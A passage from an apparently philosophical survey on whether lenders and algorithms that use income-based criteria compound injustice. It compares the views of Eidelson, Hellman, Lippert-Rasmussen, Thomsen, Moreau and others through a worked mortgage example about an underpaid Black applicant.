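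He calls this patterned inequality, and thinks that preventing it is one of the main purposes of discrimination law. Even accurate decisions add to it, because an employer who knew exactly which applicants would do the best work would still choose few people from a group that had worse schools. Real predictions make matters worse, because people who succeed against the odds look less promising beforehand than people who were always likely to succeed. In the worked example, group B makes up 49% of the applicants who would repay, but only 38% of those the lender approves.

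The patterned-inequality argument does not depend on the history behind the pattern. Eidelson would think the case for breaking up the same stereotypes and gaps just as strong if they had come about by accident. So the argument gives Darnell no personal grievance against the lender. Discrimination law gives him a claim because a loan to him would help break up the pattern. Someone equally poor from a group with no such pattern gets no claim, though he may deserve help just as much.

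The argument also depends on the loans benefiting borrowers. Eidelson imagines a bank whose cautious criteria lead to very few loans to Black applicants. If looser criteria sent many of the new borrowers into foreclosure or bankruptcy, the concern about patterned inequality could favour the original criteria, even though they produce a bigger racial gap in lending. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that borrowers who repay a mortgage each gain $50,000, and that a foreclosure costs the borrower $100,000. Of the 300 people refused because of the pay gap, 240 would repay and gain $12 million between them, while 60 would face foreclosure and lose $6 million. On these figures, the loans would do the group net harm only if fewer than two-thirds of the borrowers repaid.

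A more basic doubt is whether equality between races is a separate goal at all. *The Currency of Racial Justice* (2025) argues that, in economic matters, only a right-libertarian belief in a minimal state currently gives a plausible basis for treating it as one. On any other view, racial equality follows from wider egalitarian principles, which makes it a strange focus for the left. Eidelson can accept much of this because he doesn't value racial equality for its own sake. He objects to the stereotypes, isolation and stigma that come with racial inequality, and these might all remain under a policy that raised every low income by the same amount.

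I expect a lender to find the argument less moving than a legislator would, because refusing Darnell barely changes the racial pattern of home ownership, which thousands of lenders, employers and landlords produce together.

### What is left after subtraction

Charging Amy more for life insurance seems wrong partly because she is already badly off, through no fault of her own, and the insurer makes her worse off. Eidelson calls this concern prioritarian regard, after prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The concern doesn't depend on whether Amy suffered a crime or an illness, why the insurer raised her premium, or whether the new harm results from the old one, so the woman with an inherited heart condition has the same complaint.

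Darnell has this complaint too, and unlike the argument from patterned inequality, it is personal to him. But an equally poor White applicant can also make it, so Eidelson gives it only a supporting role in justifying discrimination law. It might not even favour approving Darnell, because a lender that cared most about the worst off could keep its income rule and give away the money it saved. In the worked example, the $360,000 it would otherwise lose on loans to the 300 would be enough to give $1,800 to each of the 200 people in group B who earn only $32,000.

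The next concern to set aside is exploitation. The legal scholar Patrick Shin argues that an employer who uses race to guess at ability profits from a correlation that injustice created. Eidelson asks why profiting in this way should be wrong in itself, apart from its effects on the pattern and on people who are already badly off. He answers that it expresses a kind of comfort with the injustice. Amy's insurer, for example, seems to treat the abuse she suffered as just another number in a table. The insurer may deplore it, but a woman with good reason to think that powerful people don't take domestic violence seriously could reasonably see the higher premium as a sign that the insurer accepts the abuse.

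Eidelson supports this reading with the example of a wealthy Black woman who has recently immigrated from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. Someone rejects her on the basis of a generalisation about Black candidates that holds only because of injustice to other people. The decision does not compound an injustice in Hellman's sense, because it does not worsen any earlier wrong to her. It still seems objectionable, apparently for the same reason as when the candidate has suffered such injustice herself. Eidelson concludes that the unease never came from the added harm to a victim.

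The remaining cases are the ones Hellman most needs, in which a company applies a sensible criterion that some people fail because of a past wrong. Eidelson changes Hellman's parole example so that the state gives prisoners a personality test instead of asking about child abuse. The test measures a trait that makes people violent, and would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. One prisoner fails it, but would have passed if nobody had abused him as a boy. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

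He treats the robbed shopkeeper the same way. A chain that opens a branch wherever it finds unmet demand could hold off while the shopkeeper recovers, but that would be charity, and probably misdirected, since other people need the money more.

Eidelson therefore distinguishes criteria by whether they would be as useful if the injustice had never happened. In the worked example, belonging to group B predicts default only because employers underpay the group, so a lender that marked Darnell down for his race would be exploiting an injustice. A lender that used his income would not be, because income would predict repayment even if every employer paid fairly. Eidelson holds that the same is true of criminal records and work histories, so an objection like Hellman's does not apply to a large share of the variables that prediction software uses.

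Conversely, Hellman's principle doesn't cover height requirements, but Eidelson's argument does when the work doesn't need them, because they help to keep women out of traditionally male jobs and because employers who impose them anyway show that they are willing to let the pattern continue. He allows that Hellman's account of sex classifications might survive his argument, since a government that uses sex as a predictor often does use an unjust pattern. But he thinks the aim of breaking down stereotypes may explain those cases better.

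### Where the intuitions part

Hellman replied in the same journal that year, in *Personal Responsibility in an Unjust World*. She agreed that racial inequality does harm, and that this is an important reason not to entrench it. But she denied that this fully explains the unease about algorithmic prediction, and maintained that individual people and companies have their own reason not to compound an injustice. As Eidelson quotes her, she also held that the wrong does not depend on what the action expresses, and suspected that her intuitions and his on this point "lead in different directions." She invited readers to consult their own intuitions, and Eidelson answered that readers should also ask whether the general principles behind their verdicts are plausible.

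Hellman and Eidelson disagree about a pair of loan applicants. Darnell and a White man both earn $40,000 and both have an 80% chance of repaying, but Darnell's employers underpay him because of discrimination, while the White man is paid what his work is worth. Hellman thinks the lender has a reason to hesitate before refusing Darnell that it doesn't have with the White man, because refusing Darnell extends his employers' wrong. Eidelson thinks that once we count how badly off each man is and how a refusal affects the racial pattern, there is no further reason to favor Darnell. The lender considers only income, not the discrimination that lowered it.

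Eidelson's test seems to give the wrong answer about past pay, though. Suppose the recruiter offers a woman $44,000 because she used to earn $40,000, and pays a man with the same skills $55,000. Her old salary is useful because it indicates how little she is likely to accept. Old salaries would indicate that even in a world without discrimination, so by Eidelson's test the recruiter exploits nothing. Yet the recruiter saves $11,000 a year because an earlier employer underpaid her for being a woman, which looks like a clear case of exploitation.

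It may be better to ask whether the company gains from the wrong. The recruiter does, but Darnell's lender loses, because it would have earned $135,000 on loans to the 300 if their employers had paid them fairly. If this is right, Eidelson's conclusion holds for an honest income rule in lending, and Hellman's intuition is more plausible for wages.

### Adding harm to people who are already unjustly worse off

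In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* (2022), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a replacement for the duty that keeps more of it than Eidelson does. He argues that a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off explains the cases better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. The duty not to cause additional harm differs from prioritarian regard because it matters that the person's position is unjust, and from Hellman's duty because the new harm doesn't have to come about through the old wrong.

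Suppose the lender turns down two underpaid women, one because of her low income and the other because it has stopped lending on flats. Under Hellman's definition, the lender compounds an injustice only against the first woman. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's duty, it has the same kind of reason to avoid both refusals, because both women have already lost money unjustly and now lose a home.

The accounts also protect different people in the worked example. The table gives each account's reason for approving the applicants the lender refused, assuming that their repayment chances are the same and that a wider racial pattern disadvantages group B.

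| Refused applicants | Hellman, strict reading | Lippert-Rasmussen | Prioritarian regard | Patterned inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in group B on $40,000, whose work is worth $50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 200 in group B on $32,000, whose work is worth $40,000 | No | Yes | Yes, and more strongly | Yes |
| 200 in group A on $40,000, fairly paid | No | Only if their position is unjust in some other way | Yes, unless they deserve it | No |

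The middle row supports Lippert-Rasmussen's account, in which the duty covers the people whom employers have left poorest. That duty would also cost the lender more, because it would lose $600,000 by approving all 500 refused applicants in group B, instead of $360,000 for the 300. The lender would still face the same practical difficulty, because a list of incomes doesn't show whose position is unjust.

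The mention of implicating ourselves in injustice brings the two closer together, because Hellman always held that an insurer who uses Amy's abuse becomes implicated in it. If avoiding such implication survives as a separate duty, then Lippert-Rasmussen has shown that Hellman's principle combines two duties, either of which can apply without the other. The flats case involves added harm without implication, and the wealthy immigrant's case may involve implication without added harm.

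Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, applies similar reasoning to risk scores such as COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. He argues that on some versions of the duty not to compound injustice, using an algorithm rarely breaches it. This could happen if the duty forbade only decisions that take the injustice itself as a reason. A credit model that contains income but no record of discrimination would then hardly ever breach it. A broader version would forbid using the model, but it would also forbid almost every other way of choosing between applicants.

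The most important of his three objections is that people can compound an injustice without disrespecting the victim. A lender might regret what employers did to Darnell, look hard for another way to approve him, find none and refuse. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that if anything is wrong with such a refusal, a separate duty to keep the burdens we impose proportionate fully explains it. Darnell's case would then depend on how much he loses by being refused, compared with what the lender would lose by approving him, rather than on the source of his low pay. A lender that avoids an expected loss of $1,200 by denying someone a house worth $50,000 to him has a weak case on those terms, and its case for refusing the White applicant on $40,000 is equally weak.

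### Disparities that harm nobody

Eidelson and Hellman both treat a racial gap in approvals as at least a sign of something wrong. In an earlier article, *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that indirect discrimination is not unjust as such, though he doesn't claim that it is usually harmless. He reasons that a neutral rule with a disproportionate effect on a group can exist in a perfectly just society, so any injustice must come from something else.

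He imagines humanities faculties whose language tests keep out many immigrants. The immigrants study law, medicine and engineering instead and end up with better lives than everyone else. The tests disadvantage them in one area of life, but it would be odd to call the result an injustice to immigrants. If justice concerns people's lives as a whole, a disadvantage in one area is not enough to show injustice.

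Averages can mislead too. In another of his examples, a rule cuts the benefits of the best-off 5% of men from 490 to 100 and raises those of all other men from 90 to 100. The average for men falls from 110 to 100 while the average for women rises, so a court that looked only at averages might find discrimination against men, even though 19 men in 20 are better off. Similarly, Duke Power's diploma requirement benefited Black workers with diplomas in one respect, because it spared them competition from Black workers without one.

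His remaining argument is that a gap compares one group with another, and so doesn't show how either group would do under a different policy. Suppose a company that chooses by qualifications hires 400 English speakers and 200 Spanish speakers. If it insisted on equal numbers, it would be less successful and would hire only 180 of each. The equal policy has no disparity, but it gives jobs to fewer Spanish speakers. Philosophers call this the levelling down objection, after an older argument against equality as an aim in itself. According to the objection, an outcome can't be more just if it is better for nobody. The lender in the worked example could level down by refusing 300 more people in group A. Both groups would then have 500 approvals, the lender would lose $135,000 in profit, and Darnell would still have no loan.

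Lippert-Rasmussen concedes that this objection isn't decisive. Some egalitarians accept that levelling down is better in one respect, and people who think criminals should suffer for its own sake already believe that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. He also accepts that there is a reason to remove a disparity if doing so would leave its victims better off, though he thinks it would be very hard to show that this is always the case. That reason probably applies to Darnell, who is likely to repay the loan and would then gain from it. Darnell also has low pay, no mortgage and probably little in savings, and nothing elsewhere in his life makes up for these combined losses. But on Lippert-Rasmussen's account, the gap of 30 percentage points does not by itself show that the rule is unjust.

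### Harm and vulnerability

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, the Danish philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen applies the same objection to computer scientists' tests of fairness. He considers a hospital program that diagnoses tumours correctly for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. If nobody can improve it for the minority, the only way to equalise accuracy is to misdiagnose more of the majority, which nobody has any reason to do. He makes parallel arguments against requiring equal rates of positive results or the same balance between false positives and false negatives, and concludes that failing such a test is never bad in itself.

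He proposes that indirect discrimination is bad when and because it causes harm. It is hard to say which decisions cause harm, and he starts with how a mistake affects the person being judged. A wrong diagnosis hurts the patient whether it is a false positive or a false negative. A wrong prediction about parole hurts the prisoner if it overstates his risk and helps him if it understates it. Mortgages fall between the two, because a refusal hurts an applicant who would have repaid and an approval may hurt one who defaults. On this account, a lender who wanted to treat Darnell well would need to know about his budget as well as his salary, and might offer him a smaller loan.

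Thomsen also says that a program's unequal treatment causes harm only if someone could have avoided it. If better training would improve the program for the minority without making it worse for the majority, its owner harms people by not retraining it. The rent check described earlier is an example. It would identify 300 people in group B and 120 in group A whom the income rule refuses and who would have repaid, and the lender would profit from using it. On Thomsen's account, the lender harms all 420 by not running the check, but would be responsible for much less if no such check existed.

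Cases where the number of places is fixed are harder. In the commuting example, an employer that ignores distance hires more people from group B, but 900 applicants go without a job either way, so neither policy seems to do more harm than the other. Thomsen calls this the musical chairs objection. He answers that the same refusal hurts some people more than others. Members of groups that have suffered discrimination are often poorer and have less to fall back on, so moving refusals onto them increases the total harm. A visible pattern of refusals can also damage a whole group's trust and self-respect, and encourage others to think less of it.

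On this account, the earlier injustice matters because it causes vulnerability. Darnell's low pay has left him with less saved, so losing the mortgage probably hurts him more than it would hurt a richer man. This gives him a complaint against the lender that doesn't depend on any special principle about compounding. The White applicant on the same income has nearly the same complaint, unless his family can lend him a deposit. Thomsen admits that developers who take vulnerability seriously will often have to treat groups differently in the program itself. In American lending that is direct discrimination, so the lender cannot lawfully follow the account.

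### Being treated as an equal

Darnell would also say that a society that keeps refusing people like him doesn't treat him as anybody's equal, and an account based on harm alone may miss this. The philosopher Sophia Moreau builds a theory around that idea, which she defends in *Equality, Subordination, and Methodology in Discrimination Theory* against seven critics of her book *Faces of Inequality*. In her theory, a policy can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can help to place some social groups above others. It can deny someone the freedom to make important decisions without having to treat other people's assumptions about her race or sex as a drawback. And it can leave someone without a good that she needs to be, and be seen as, an equal.

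On this theory, unlike the argument from patterned inequality, any wrong is one the lender does to Darnell. Whether refusing him a loan wrongs him depends on what the loan would make possible where he lives. If families there need to own a home to get decent schools and a say in local affairs, and every lender has the same cut-off, a refusal might well deny him something he needs to stand as an equal. If he can rent a good house on the next street, it probably doesn't. The theory also suggests that the remedy could be something other than a loan on ordinary terms, such as a shared-ownership scheme. The earlier discrimination matters as evidence of Black people's standing in that society, and Darnell wouldn't have to prove that his own employer took part in it.

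Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, another philosopher, makes the same point about history more directly. He holds that indirect discrimination can be wrong even if no direct discrimination came before it. On his view, Darnell could object to the income rule even if Black workers earned less for reasons that involved no discrimination by any employer, provided that the rule added to their disadvantage without adequate justification. British courts take a similar approach, since a claimant there doesn't have to explain why a rule disadvantages her group. This approach is practical for a lender, which cannot investigate thousands of employers. But many people think Darnell's case is worse than that of someone whose pay is low through bad luck, and Cossette-Lefebvre's view leaves no room for that distinction.

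### Fair procedures

The remaining accounts concern how the lender reaches its decision. Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach start from the old rule that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, and argue that we can't tell which cases are alike without looking at the social structures behind them. Darnell and the White applicant on $40,000 have the same chance of repaying, but the lender's form doesn't record that only Darnell's job is worth $50,000. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want designers of scoring systems to take account of the effects of structural injustice, and users to respond to the scores with caution. They also warn against acting too quickly on beliefs that rest on very uncertain evidence from an algorithm.

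Caution helps most where the evidence is uncertain. An applicant with a sparse credit file and one missed payment several years ago may be a much better risk than her score suggests, and a loan officer who looked further could find that out. The lender in the worked example has no such doubt. People who earn $40,000 repay 80% of the time, and reflecting on why Darnell earns $40,000 doesn't change that rate. A fairer procedure would give the lender a reason to look for the rent check. But if there were nothing to find, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's requirement would leave the lender knowing more about Darnell and facing the same $1,200 loss.

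Others would keep history out of the procedure. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), Hinsch separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of its results. He agrees that leaving race out of the data is not enough to make a procedure fair, and proposes one formal test instead. A procedure does not discriminate if its predictions are right equally often in every group. The lender's score is equally well calibrated for both groups, so by this test the lender does not discriminate against Darnell. Any complaint Darnell has belongs to distributive justice, where Hinsch adds two further requirements, one of them about proportionality.

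This division of labour helps Darnell, because he can object to the outcome without having to call an accurate score biased. But requiring equal predictive values can harm people like him when the same score reflects different risks in different groups. Bakker and colleagues found that a credit score of 650 understated the risk of Black borrowers aged 35 to 42 as a group. To make a score of 650 mean the same thing for both groups, a lender would have to treat Black borrowers as riskier than their scores suggest. It would then refuse more of them, and in the United States it would be discriminating directly.

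Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects the calibration requirement that such a lender would be trying to meet. He argues that calibration isn't necessary for fairness when no algorithm is involved, and that algorithms should be treated the same way. Few people would call a loan officer unfair merely because the applicants she marks as "probably fine" repay slightly more often in one group than in another. If a human judge can be fair without equal predictive values, a lender doesn't wrong its White applicants by leaving the scores alone, even though a Black applicant with the same score is, on average, a greater risk.
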